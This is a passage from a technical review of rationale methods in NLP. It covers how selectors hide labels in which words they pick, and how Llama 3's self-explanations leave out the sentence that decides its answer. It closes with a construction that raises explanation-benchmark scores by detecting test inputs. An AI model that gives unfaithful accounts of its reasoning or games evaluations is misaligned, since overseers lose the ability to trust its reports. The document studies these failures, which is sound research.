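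Another lemma extends this to uncertain labels by assigning each mask a list of probabilities. A 145-word review has 146 masks that keep at most one word, enough for the selector to encode the probability of "positive" as a whole percentage from 0 to 100. If the selector can keep up to two words, there are 10,586 masks.

These codes use positions. Lei and colleagues' predictor processes only the selected words, one after another, so it doesn't receive their positions. That rules out a code like the one for digits, but not a code made from the words themselves, such as "the" and the comma, which occur in most reviews.

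The lemmas describe the best possible solution, which training might never find, but L2X came close to it. Limited to one pixel per handwritten digit, L2X classified 96.0% of the images correctly, compared with 97.8% for a model that used every pixel.

### Words that decide which other words matter

Encoding can also be partial. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. An abnormal level of troponin, a substance in the blood, indicates heart injury, so a heart scan is the most informative next test. If the level is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. Troponin is a control-flow input, one that determines which other inputs matter. An instruction in a text to reverse what was just said has the same role.

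By their lemma on control flow, an optimal jointly trained selector leaves such inputs out. The lemma applies to labels that follow a decision tree in which each branch ends in a different set of inputs. The proof compares a selector that picks the troponin level and the heart scan with one that picks only the scan. The predictor does equally well with both, since a selected heart scan already implies that troponin was abnormal. The second selector incurs a smaller penalty, so it scores better in training, but a doctor reading its rationale would not learn that the troponin test mattered.

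*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) shows that the branches don't need to end in different sets. In one example, ice cream sells only when the temperature is at least 25°C. The selector can pick the temperature on cold days and leave it out on warm ones, so that a missing temperature means "warm". In general, the selector can omit such an input at least as often as its most common range occurs without losing accuracy. If half the days are warm, it can omit the temperature half the time.

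Both groups tested this on artificial data with 11 random inputs, where the sign of the eleventh input decides which of the others affect the label. A correct rationale therefore always includes the eleventh input. In Jethani and colleagues' experiments on three versions of the data, L2X selected it in 24%, 31% and 62% of examples, and INVASE in 41%, 47% and 38%. Ellinson and colleagues found medians of about 58% for L2X and 51% for INVASE, close to the 50% they expected from theory.

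The lemma on control flow predicts 0%. Jethani and colleagues attribute the difference to incomplete training in INVASE and to L2X having to select a fixed number of inputs even when fewer would do. In one set of runs with slightly correlated inputs, INVASE selected the eleventh input only 6% of the time. In Ellinson and colleagues' main experiment, INVASE found 83–90% of the relevant inputs, and adding the eleventh wherever it was missing would have raised that to over 99%.

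### Training the predictor on random subsets

A predictor learns a code by training on the selector's masks. To prevent this, Jethani and colleagues' scoring method, EVAL-X, trains a separate predictor on random masks that keep each input with probability 0.5, regardless of the example. These masks carry no information about the label, so the predictor has to rely on the values of the inputs it receives. As with word dropout for GPT-2, the predictor would ideally output the label's true probability given those values alone. EVAL-X then scores a rationale by how well this predictor performs when given only that rationale. *Don't be fooled* (2023) explains that the evaluator shouldn't train on the rationales it will score, because it could learn their code and rate them highly.

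REAL-X uses the same idea to train a selector. It trains the predictor only on randomly masked examples, then trains the selector to pick inputs from which this predictor can predict the label, with a penalty for each input picked. Picking "the" for positive reviews no longer helps, because the predictor never learns to associate "the" with the positive label.

The table shows results on handwritten digits. BASE-X is a version of REAL-X that trains the two networks jointly.

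| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's 11.4% is about what guessing among ten digits would give. Comparing BASE-X with REAL-X is more informative because they use the same gradient method and penalty, so the 30-point difference between them under EVAL-X comes from how the predictor is trained.

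The way Jethani and colleagues chose the settings probably exaggerates the problem. For each method, they took the smallest selection that kept accuracy within 5% of the full model's. Encoding is the easiest way to keep accuracy that high with a small selection, so the rule favors settings that encode.

EVAL-X's scores for very small selections are also uncertain. A random mask keeps 392 of the 784 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so EVAL-X is practically never trained on one pixel alone. Vafa and colleagues had to change how they drew subsets for the same reason. L2X's low score is still believable, because the pixel it selected could be part of the black background, which looks the same whatever the digit. With 11 inputs there are only 2,048 subsets, so Jethani and colleagues could check EVAL-X by training a separate model for each one. EVAL-X scored every method slightly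 too low, but REAL-X came first on all three datasets under both evaluations.

On this artificial data, REAL-X always selected the control-flow input, but it also selected more irrelevant inputs than INVASE. On one dataset, irrelevant inputs made up 10.7% of REAL-X's selections, compared with 1.3% of INVASE's.

A further test used chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X classified 75.0% correctly with its own predictor but 54.0% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they contained enough information for a diagnosis. The average ranks, with 1 as the best, were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. The selections appeared in random order, so the radiologists could only guess from the selections themselves which method was which. Their ranking is evidence that REAL-X's rationales are plausible,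 but not that they are faithful.

### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding exactly. Let v be a set of positions, x_v the values of the inputs there, and E_v a variable that is 1 if the selector picks exactly those positions and 0 otherwise. The selector encodes if, for rationales that occur with more than zero probability,

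p(y | x_v, E_v = 1) ≠ p(y | x_v)

In words, it encodes if knowing that the selector picked these inputs changes the probability of the label beyond what their values already show.

Their main example has three bits, a, b and c, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 90% of cases, the label equals a if c is 1 and b if c is 0. In the other 10%, it is the opposite value. Suppose a selector picks a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, and never shows c.

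If the rationale is "a = 1", anyone who knows how the selector works can infer that c is 1, so the label is 1 with probability 0.9. The value of a alone supports a probability of only 0.7. Half the time c is 1 and the probability is 0.9. The other half, the label depends on b, and a gives no information about b, so the probability is 0.5. Because 0.9 and 0.7 differ, the selector encodes.

Adding c to the rationale solves the problem. The values "a = 1, c = 1" alone give a probability of 0.9, and the selector's choice adds no information because c determines it. If a selector always picks a, it doesn't encode either, because its choice never varies. But its rationales are less useful, giving a probability of only 0.7. The absence of encoding guarantees that a rationale omits nothing predictive that affected the selection, but the selection may still be poor.

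The definition also covers cases where the selected inputs are irrelevant. Puli and colleagues describe a selector that picks a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair color when it isn't.

In another of their cases, a review says that the writer's day was terrible and that the movie was "not great". The selector uses "not great" to work out that the review is negative, then picks "terrible" as the rationale because that word alone is stronger evidence of a negative review. The rationale looks convincing because the label is right and the word fits it, but "terrible" describes the day, not the movie. This kind of encoding is probably the hardest for a reader to notice.

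### Scores that detect encoding

Puli and colleagues distinguish two degrees to which a score can be sensitive to encoding. A score is a weak detector if only selectors that don't encode can get the best possible value, and a strong detector if every selector that doesn't encode scores higher than every selector that does.

EVAL-X is a weak detector of encoding. Its score is the average log-probability of the label given only the selected values. The score is highest when those values support the same prediction as the full input, so the choice of inputs can add no information about the label. But a selector limited to short rationales usually can't reach the highest score, and below it EVAL-X may give a higher score to a selector that encodes than to one that doesn't.

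Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × I(E_v; y | x_v)

The last term is the mutual information between the selector's choice and the label, given the selected values, averaged over rationales. It measures how much the choice reveals about the label beyond those values, and it is zero only if the selector doesn't encode. For the three bits, with natural logarithms and α = 20, the formulas give these scores:

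| Selected inputs | EVAL-X | Penalty | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, plus a or b depending on c | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| a or b depending on c | −0.44 | 2.04 | −2.48 |
| always a | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| always c | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

EVAL-X ranks the encoding selector in the second row above two that don't encode. STRIPE-X puts it last.

The proof that STRIPE-X is a strong detector depends on the −0.69 in the last row, which is the score for predicting the label from no inputs. A selector can't score below that unless it encodes, and any selector that encodes receives some penalty, so a large enough α brings its score below −0.69. The α required depends on the selector, and one that encodes only a little could go undetected at any given value. Puli and colleagues used 20 because it separated the cases they already knew. In practice, the penalty also has to be estimated with trained models,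 and multiplying it by 20 magnifies their errors.

They then tested REAL-X with a limit of one input. On artificial data like the three-bit example, it made the same choice as the encoding selector for at least 80% of inputs. Poor training can't explain this, because they calculated REAL-X's best choice directly. In a second test, each image consisted of four patches, and the color of one patch decided which of two animal pictures determined the label. REAL-X selected the right animal picture every time and never the color patch.

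Training the predictor separately stops it from using a code, but the selector can still produce one. In the three-bit example, REAL-X's predictor correctly gives "a = 1" a probability of 0.7, but the selector still does best by picking whichever bit agrees with the likely label, and that choice depends on c. Selecting the first bit improves the average log-probability by 0.25, and adding c improves it by 0.12. Even without a strict limit on the number of inputs, REAL-X's best rationale is therefore a single bit when the penalty per selected input is between 0.12 and 0.25. Jethani and colleagues got perfect results for REAL-X on the control-flow input, but with penalties low enough for REAL-X to include it.

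Puli and colleagues also argue that two other scores, ROAR and FRESH, aren't even weak detectors. ROAR removes the rationale, trains a new predictor on what remains, and gives a high score if that predictor does badly. If c is 1 and the selector removes a, the remaining bits contain no information about the label, so the encoding selector gets the best score.

However, their account of FRESH is mistaken. They write that it also predicts from the unselected inputs, but in Jain and colleagues' description the predictor trains and runs only on the selected text. The published proof therefore doesn't apply to FRESH. Its conclusion still holds, because a predictor trained on the encoding selector's rationales would learn that the selected bit matches the label 90% of the time, which is as accurate as a prediction from all three bits.

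### What greedy search leaves out

Although greedy rationalization has no trained selector, and the model it explains is never trained on its rationales, its choice of words can still encode the answer. Puli and colleagues don't discuss greedy search, but a short calculation extends their example to it.

Suppose a is 1, b is 0 and c is 1, and the model knows the true probability of the label for every subset of the bits, which makes it perfectly compatible. From all three bits, it predicts 1 with probability 0.9. The search starts with no bits and tries each one:

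| Bit added | Probability of label 1 |
|---|---|
| a = 1 | 0.7 |
| b = 0 | 0.3 |
| c = 1 | 0.5 |

The search picks a, and the model's top answer is now 1, as required, so the search stops without showing c. Yet if c had been 0, the model would have predicted 0 with probability 0.9. The search misses c because c doesn't help on its own, which is also why it can miss "not".

The result also meets the definition of encoding. The search returns a bit that equals the model's top answer, whatever the three bits are. That answer is correct 90% of the time, but the bit's value alone supports only 70% accuracy.

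Trying every subset wouldn't help, since a is the smallest sufficient subset. The problem is that a rationale only has to preserve the top answer. If that answer's probability also had to reach 0.75, the search would continue past a. Adding b would lower the probability to 0.5 and adding c would raise it to 0.9, so the rationale would be a and c. If every rationale had to preserve the model's full probabilities, rationales would be longer, but none could encode the answer, by the same argument that makes EVAL-X a weak detector.

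### Selection rules that prevent encoding

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, look for selectors whose choices reveal nothing about the label or the unselected inputs. They prove that a selector meets this requirement if and only if the probability of a selection depends only on the selected values. Greedy search violates this condition because it looks for words that support an already known answer and compares all the candidates before rejecting most of them.

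One of their examples shows how much the choice can reveal. The label is the sum of two independent bits. If both bits are 1, the selector picks the first. If exactly one is 1, it picks the second, and if both are 0, it picks nothing. It selects only 0.75 bits on average, yet each possible rationale identifies both bits and therefore the label.

Their method, SUWR, reveals inputs in steps. Each decision depends only on the values already revealed, and nothing revealed can be hidden again. In the three-bit example, it could reveal c and then, depending on c's value, a or b, which is exactly the desired rationale. SUWR is harder to apply to ordinary text because its first decision is made before any words are revealed, so it has to follow the same rule for every text. The decisive word in a film review could be anywhere, so SUWR might have to reveal many useless words to find it.

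Ellinson and colleagues instead try to hide which inputs were omitted. Their model, Hide&Seek, blends each input with a value drawn at random from the data, giving the random value more weight when the input is less important. The predictor then has difficulty telling an omitted temperature from a real one. Although Hide&Seek trains both networks jointly, its median rate of selecting the control-flow input was 100%, the same as REAL-X's, and a run took about 5 seconds instead of 76. None of the five main experiments uses text, where random replacement words would produce gibberish.

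They also state that encoding would be impossible if each input were either kept or fully replaced, with replacements drawn to fit the kept values. That isn't quite true, because the selection depends on the input. Suppose the input includes many coin flips unrelated to the label. The selector could keep the heads in positive examples and the tails in negative ones, and new flips would replace the rest. The predictor would then receive about 75% heads in positive examples and 25% in negative ones. This code keeps about half the flips, though, so a penalty for each selected input discourages it.

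### Asking a language model for its own rationale

Researchers can also ask a language model which words it relied on. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, an open model from Meta, using 10,000 generated reviews with the same structure. The first sentence applies one adjective to the writer's day and another to the movie. The second contains either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. It is a control-flow sentence because it determines which adjective describes the movie.

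Llama 3 had to give the sentiment of a movie review and select words from the review to explain it. In one review, the day was "resplendent" and the movie was "hollow". When the review ended with "that is it", the model selected only "hollow". When it ended with an instruction to swap the two adjectives, the model selected "resplendent". In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 selected the adjective that describes the movie but left out the sentence that determines which adjective does so.

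Puli and colleagues calculated STRIPE-X for the 8,136 reviews with the five most common selections. Subtracting 20 times the mutual information (0.114) from the EVAL-X score (−0.497) gives −2.78. That is far below −0.69, the lowest score possible without encoding.

The prompt may be partly responsible, because its instructions were to include all the words the model had looked at but also to select as few words as possible. A person given the same instructions might also answer "hollow". The selection is still a misleading explanation because it suggests that the second sentence made no difference.

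Nobody seems to have published a repeat of this test with a newer model. The closest studies from 2025 and 2026 ask models for edits or written explanations rather than subsets of words, with mixed results. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models for the smallest edit that would change their own answer, and found a trade-off between changing the answer and keeping the edit small. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models were better at finding edits that changed their own predictions, and those edits overlapped more with the words people had marked. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations help other models predict what it will do. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

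*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) comes closest to checking for a missing control-flow word. It inserts words into a text and records whether they change the model's decision and whether the model's explanation mentions them. Training rewards the model for mentioning the inserted words exactly when they changed the decision. If the inserted words were an instruction to reverse the adjectives and they changed the decision, an explanation that cited only "resplendent" would fail.

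## What is guaranteed when the predictor sees only the rationale

When Llama 3 lists the words behind its answer, the answer may not depend on those words. In a select-then-predict model it must, because the predictor receives only the selected words. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls this property "certification of exclusion" and contrasts it with attention, where a word with a low weight can still have a large effect. The property holds even if the selector encodes the label in its choice of words, but it applies only to the predictor, not to the selector.

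### The guarantee and its limit

If sel(x) is the mask for the text x, the model computes

ŷ = pred(sel(x) ⊙ x)

where ⊙ means keeping the words whose mask value is 1. If we hold the mask fixed and replace an unselected word, the prediction can't change. But the selector reads the whole text, so a new word can lead to a new mask and therefore a new prediction. The guarantee would extend to the whole model only if the selection never depended on unselected words, for example if the selector always picked the first ten words.

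Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, give an example of a model that scores film reviews from 0 to 1:

| Text contains | Word selected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "very good" | very | 1.0 |
| "not good" | not | 0.1 |
| "good" without either | good | 0.8 |
| none of these | none | 0.5 |

For "The movie was very good", the rationale is "very". Deleting the unselected word "good" lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.5, although the predictor never received that word. Camburu and colleagues call this a handshake, because the two networks in effect use "very" as a shared code.

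They tested Lei and colleagues' model for handshakes by running the whole model again on each rationale. In the example, the selector picks nothing when given only "very", which exposes the handshake. On the beer reviews, the second selection differed from the first in 15.9% of cases for appearance, 72.0% for smell and 39.2% for palate. Some of these differences are harmless, such as dropping an "a" at the end of a phrase.

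Camburu and colleagues also argue that if the selection stays the same, the unselected words had no effect, but this doesn't follow. A selector that encodes positive reviews as "the" may well pick "the" again when given only that word, so the review passes the test even though the other words determined the choice. The test can detect some such codes but can't rule them out.

### Training the two parts separately

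FRESH, the method of Jain and colleagues, keeps the exclusion guarantee but avoids joint training. It has three steps:

1. Train a support model, here a version of BERT, to predict labels from whole texts.
2. Score each word by its attention weight or gradient in the support model, and select the highest-scoring words up to a set length.
3. Train a new predictor on the selected words only.

The scores don't have to explain the support model faithfully, because the support model doesn't make the final prediction. The new predictor receives only the words selected using the scores, whichever words those are.

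The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, as a percentage. All the models use BERT, and the selected words don't have to be adjacent. The column headings show the share of words kept.

| Method | Film sentences (20%) | News topics (20%) | Medical trials (10%) | Film reviews (30%) | Questions on passages (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 90 | 94 | 73 | 95 | 68 |
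| Lei et al. | 74 | 92 | 47 | 87 | 64 |
| FRESH, attention | 81 | 91 | 66 | 94 | 63 |
| FRESH, gradients | 68 | 86 | 62 | 93 | 66 |

FRESH comes close to the whole-text model on film reviews but scores at least nine points lower on film sentences, which average 17 words, so a fifth of the text is only three or four words. Its clearest advantage is that its scores vary less between runs. Over five runs on film sentences, FRESH with attention scored between 80 and 82, while Lei and colleagues' model scored between 47 and 84, so the older model's best run beat every run of FRESH. Jain and colleagues also cut the older model's rationales to the set length at test time, which may have reduced its accuracy.

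Separate training rules out interlocking, since the selection is final before the predictor starts to learn. It also removes the reward for encoding, because the selector isn't trained on the predictor's loss, but encoding can still occur. The support model is trained to predict the label from the whole text, so its scores can depend on the label it predicts. If its attention fell on periods in positive reviews and on commas in negative ones, the new predictor could learn to tell the classes apart by punctuation. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't explain why it selected a particular rationale, or how the predictor uses it.

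For medical trials and questions about passages, the predictor also receives the question, so the guarantee covers only the passage. Some tasks need the question. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) examines written reasons for answers to commonsense questions. In one example, the reason is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time, and the possible answers are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". Without the question, it is unclear which answer is right. Models that received both the question and the reason were 5–12% more accurate than those that received only the reason.

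### Which model the rationale explains

FRESH produces two models that can classify a text, a support model and a predictor, and its rationales explain only the predictor. If we treat the F1 scores on film sentences as rough accuracies, the support model is right 90% of the time and the attention-based predictor 81%, so they must disagree on at least 9% of the sentences. For those sentences, the predictor's answer from the rationale differs from the support model's, so the rationale can't explain the support model's answer. Even where the two models agree, they may reach the answer in different ways.

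The same applies to every select-then-predict model. A hospital that wants to know why its existing classifier flagged a patient can't find out by training one of these models on the same records. It can replace the classifier with the new model, whose predictor uses only the selected words, but then it has to accept the new model's mistakes.

Liu and colleagues describe the method's purpose as "data-centric", meaning that it explains how texts relate to labels, not what a specific model does. In their view, rationales can also help clean data, since a classifier trained only on the selected words may be more robust. But the exclusion guarantee doesn't help with this purpose, because it holds even when the rationale for a positive appearance rating is just a period, as in their example.

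### What people would use a rationale for

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that a rationale can meet the exclusion guarantee and still be useless or misleading. They begin with three things people might do with a rationale, which they call a highlight:

- **Dispute:** Someone affected by a decision can object that the model ignored an important word, or that the selected words should have led to a different decision.
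- **Debugging:** A developer can find out whether the model selected the wrong words or drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones.
- **Advice:** A user who doesn't know the answer can trust the model more if the selected words look relevant, and less if they don't.

All three assume that the predictor responds to what the selected words mean. Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "Trojan explanation" for a rationale that carries information in some other way, such as by encoding the label in the position, number or choice of the selected words. The predictor can also treat one class as the default. If the selector picks out praise whenever it finds any, the predictor can predict "negative" whenever it receives none, so the rationale for a negative review may consist of neutral words.

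A Trojan explanation often looks odd, so the reader can at least tell that something may be wrong. In Jacovi and Goldberg's other case, the dominant selector, the explanation can look entirely reasonable. Their example is a review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A model wrongly classifies it as negative because "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in its training data. But the selector has also learned to imitate human rationales, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason, so it passes "disappointed" to the predictor instead.

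For example, suppose 90% of reviews containing "Iran" are negative, but only 60% of those containing "disappointed" are, since people also write "not disappointed". If the selector passes on "disappointed" only when the review also contains "Iran", about 90% of the rationales consisting of "disappointed" come from negative reviews, so the predictor learns to answer "negative" with probability 0.9 when it sees that word. This is encoding as Puli and colleagues define it, because the selection raises the probability of "negative" from 0.6 to 0.9.

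The rationale "disappointed" then fails in all three uses. The director can't object to the role of "Iran" without knowing about it. A developer might add training reviews with "not disappointed", which wouldn't fix the problem. A user would take the error for an innocent misreading. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the prediction to positive and reveal the real cause, but someone who saw only the rationale would have no reason to try it.

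This weakens one of the main reasons for wanting the guarantee. Jain and colleagues write that, without faithful explanations, we can't know whether a model exploits sensitive features such as gender. But a select-then-predict model can use a person's gender to choose the rationale and then leave gender out of the rationale. To be sure that a word has no influence, one has to hide it from the selector as well as the predictor.

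### Predicting the decision without reading the words

To find out whether such signals occur in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict each model's decision without using the meaning of the selected words. In one test, they gave a recurrent network only the mask. In the other, they gave a small network the rationale's length and the number of punctuation marks and capital letters in it. For comparison, they repeated the second test with the same counts taken from the whole text. The table gives the percentage of decisions predicted correctly.

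| Data | Chance | Mask, Lei et al. | Mask, FRESH | Counts, whole text | Counts, Lei et al. | Counts, FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 | 51.2 | 57.8 | 52.5 |
| Electronics reviews | 50.0 | 60.8 | 58.4 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 57.7 |
| News topics | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 | 41.4 | 46.8 | 43.3 |

FRESH's masks reveal less than those from Lei and colleagues' model on all three datasets, as expected if joint training rewards encoding, but they still reveal something. On the medical trials, FRESH's masks predicted 38.9% of decisions, compared with 33.5% for those from Lei and colleagues' model and 33.3% by chance.

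Jacovi and Goldberg say the mask test shows only that nothing guarantees the predictor ignores the signal. Beating chance is also weak evidence, because a mask has one entry per word and so reveals the text's length. For news topics, counts from the whole text, which include length, predict 41.4% of decisions, as many as the mask does. The 69.1% on IMDB is harder to explain this way, because there the whole-text counts are barely better than chance. Even an ideal selector would leave a pattern in the mask if, for instance, negative reviews tend to put their complaints at the end.

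The punctuation test has a better baseline, which the rationales beat by 1 to 7 points. The differences are small and have no error bars. EVAL-X provides stronger evidence of encoding.

### Predicting first and selecting afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg think readers interpret a rationale either as a summary, chosen before any decision about the answer, or as evidence, chosen to support a decision already made. A select-then-predict model guarantees neither. The selector may already have determined a label, in which case the rationale isn't a neutral summary. The rationale isn't evidence for an earlier decision either, because the model formally predicts a label only after selecting the words. To guarantee a summary, the selector would have to work without any information about the task, and Jacovi and Goldberg knew of no model with that property.

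Their own proposal, predict-select-verify, aims for evidence:

1. The predictor makes its prediction from the whole text.
2. The selector picks some words.
3. The predictor runs again on those words alone, and the rationale counts only if the prediction is the same.

The selector can no longer influence the decision, and accuracy is the same as the whole-text model's. In Jacovi and Goldberg's comparison on nine datasets, by contrast, Lei and colleagues' model made 7% to 160% more errors than a model given the whole text.

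The exclusion guarantee no longer holds when the predictor sees the whole text, because every word can then affect the prediction directly. The rationale shows only that its words would have been enough. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this and don't present the rationale as all the evidence the predictor used.

Verification also rules out few selections. In the "not bad beer" example, even the empty subset would pass. Jacovi and Goldberg recognize this problem and that a useful method has to find meaningful selections.

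They also state that predict-select-verify makes dominant selectors impossible. That is true in the sense that the selector can't steer the predictor, but the reader may still be misled. Suppose a model that reads the whole film review calls it negative with a probability of 0.9 because of "Iran". If the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.6 from "disappointed" alone, that word passes the check, and the reader gets the same misleading rationale as before. A check that required the rationale to preserve the probability of 0.9 would reject it.

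To get more meaningful rationales, Jacovi and Goldberg make them contrastive, so that they explain why the model predicted one class rather than another. The user picks the other class and highlights words that seem to support it. If the model predicts that class from those words alone, a search finds the fewest additional words that restore the original prediction. In the beer example, a user might ask why the review isn't negative and highlight "bad", which alone gives "positive" a probability of 0.10. Adding "beer" raises it to 0.12, while adding "not" raises it to 0.80, so the answer is "not", which a greedy search undervalues.

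In one of Jacovi and Goldberg's real examples, a model assigned a news story about a flaw in Siemens phones to science and technology instead of business. Without the headline, the model classified the story correctly. Adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline brought the error back. This is useful for debugging, but they give only a handful of such examples and don't measure whether people do better with them. The search also tries every combination, which is feasible only for short texts or small additions.

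The greedy search by Vafa and colleagues follows the same order, with GPT-2 as the predictor. *This Reads Like That* (2023) describes predict-select-verify as building a rationale until it is sufficient, which is how the greedy search works. The two methods also prepare their models similarly, since Jacovi and Goldberg fine-tune BERT on randomly selected words as well as whole texts.

Vafa and colleagues look for a short rationale among the many sufficient ones, while Jacovi and Goldberg let the user choose which alternatives the prediction is compared with. A rationale for "constitutionality" has to make it more probable than each of the roughly 50,000 other tokens. A user could instead ask a contrastive question, such as only why GPT-2 gave it a higher probability than "ruling", and fewer words might be enough to answer that.

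### Whether anyone understands the selector

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, also blame the selector but reach the opposite conclusion, that rationales should come before the prediction. They object that running a model on text with masked words can produce arbitrary answers. Fine-tuning on partial texts partly answers this objection. They argue above all that people should understand how the selector works.

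They support this with a constructed model. An ordinary classifier reads the whole text, and the selector then picks the first word if the classifier's answer is positive and the first two if it is negative. The predictor can recover the answer by counting the words. This model is as accurate as the ordinary classifier and no easier to understand. The selector could hide the signal better by picking the three most positive words for one answer and the three most negative for the other. Adding a third network that penalizes leaving out evidence wouldn't help, because the selector could include the evidence along with the signal.

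Zheng and colleagues compare a rationale to the list of numbers that an image classifier computes just before its final step. Those numbers also determine the output, and similar images have similar numbers, but few people would call them an explanation. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a person can read a rationale and check whether it supports the answer, but it does show that making a model predict from a small intermediate result doesn't by itself make the model understandable.

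They then tested how stable the selection is by taking sentences from film reviews and replacing one noun, verb or adjective with a close synonym, such as "piece" with "slice". They kept only the cases where the prediction stayed the same. The rationale changed in 22.6% of these cases for a model trained by Lei and colleagues' method and in 33.5% for Bastings and colleagues' HardKuma model. With HardKuma, the more accurate of the two, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced.

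Most of these changes added or removed a single word. Some are to be expected, because when two sets of words are almost equally good, a slight change in the text can switch the selection from one to the other. Each rationale still correctly shows which words the predictor received. The instability is more of a problem for someone who assumes that an omitted word didn't matter.

Finally, Zheng and colleagues showed graduate students with machine learning experience ten examples of a model's selections, then asked them to match pairs of rationales to the original and altered sentences. The students got 45 of 80 right, when guessing would give about 40. The task was very hard because the two sentences differed by one synonym, so the result doesn't show that people can't predict broader patterns in the model's selections. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and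 colleagues, 2023) also found limitations in self-explaining networks for graph data and in the measures used to judge their faithfulness.

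## Testing rationales against people and against the model

Most tests of rationales compare the selected words with words that people marked, or measure how the model's output changes when words are removed. The ERASER benchmark, by DeYoung and colleagues, does both. In each of its seven datasets, people have marked the evidence for the labels. The shortest inputs are pairs of sentences (e-SNLI), which average 16 tokens, and the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. The longest are reports of medical trials (Evidence Inference), which average 4,761 tokens. The other five datasets contain film reviews, commonsense questions (CoS-E), yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles (BoolQ), claims to check against a document (FEVER) and reading-comprehension questions (MultiRC).

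### Overlap with the words people marked

ERASER measures the overlap between the two selections word by word with token F1, and phrase by phrase with intersection over union (IOU). IOU divides the number of words that two phrases share by the number that appear in either.

Suppose an annotator marks the six words "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and a model selects only the last three. The IOU is 3/6 = 0.5, which isn't a match because ERASER requires an IOU above 0.5. If the model also selects "pleasant", the IOU rises to 0.67 and the phrase counts as a match. Token F1 rises only from 0.67 to 0.80.

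Rationales made of scattered words can score reasonably well on token F1 but poorly on IOU. On film reviews, Lei and colleagues' model had a token F1 of 0.32 but an F1 of 0.01 when phrases were matched by IOU. Individual annotators had a token F1 of 0.62 against the majority on BoolQ and 0.87 on FEVER, so a model that scores 0.6 is close to human agreement on BoolQ but well below it on FEVER.

### Scores from removing words

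ERASER's sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores don't involve people. If m is the probability of the predicted class, x the whole text and r the rationale, they are m(x) − m(r), where lower is better, and m(x) − m(x without r), where higher is better. Removing any words can change a prediction, so the scores need a reference point, and ERASER uses randomly chosen words. In the "not bad beer" example, there are three ways to select two words:

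| Words selected | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| not, beer | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| bad, beer | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| **average** | **0.39** | **0.47** |

"Not bad" scores much better than a random pair on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. The other pairs split the phrase, and leaving "bad" without "not" lowers the probability more than removing both words. A high comprehensiveness score can therefore mean that the removal damaged the meaning of the remaining text, not that the rationale contained all the evidence.

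For methods that score every word instead of selecting a subset, ERASER selects the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averages the results, so all methods select the same number of words. The table shows four ways of scoring words for the same film-review classifier. LIME removes random words and fits a linear model to the changes in the prediction. Agreement with annotators is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every word the annotators marked ranks above every word they didn't.

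| Method | Agreement with annotators | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

The words LIME selects match human annotations only slightly better than random words do, but LIME scores best on the other two measures. It has an advantage on those measures because they test words by removing them from the input, and LIME ranks words in a similar way. Across the seven datasets, attention agreed best with annotators on five, and LIME had the best comprehensiveness score on six.

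When the measures conflict like this, agreement with people can't show which method is more faithful. In the film reviews where Chang and colleagues added punctuation that matched the label, a classifier might rely on the punctuation. Its faithful rationale would then be a comma, which no annotator would mark, so the rationale's F1 would be 0. A method that returned "a wonderful film" would score well but hide the classifier's reliance on the comma.

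Agreement is more informative when we already know which words the model received, as with Lei and colleagues' predictor on the beer reviews.

### Raising the scores without changing the rationales

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend on how a model treats incomplete texts, which can be largely unrelated to how it treats whole ones. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) used this to raise both scores without changing the predictions or rationales for whole texts.

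One system puts a detector in front of an existing classifier. The detector is a BERT model that learns to distinguish three kinds of input: whole reviews, rationales, and the words left over after removing a rationale. It also recognizes which label the rationale or leftover words belong to. The original classifier handles whole reviews as usual. If the input is a rationale for "positive", the system outputs "positive" with probability 1. If the input is the words left over after removing such a rationale, the system gives "positive" a probability of 0.

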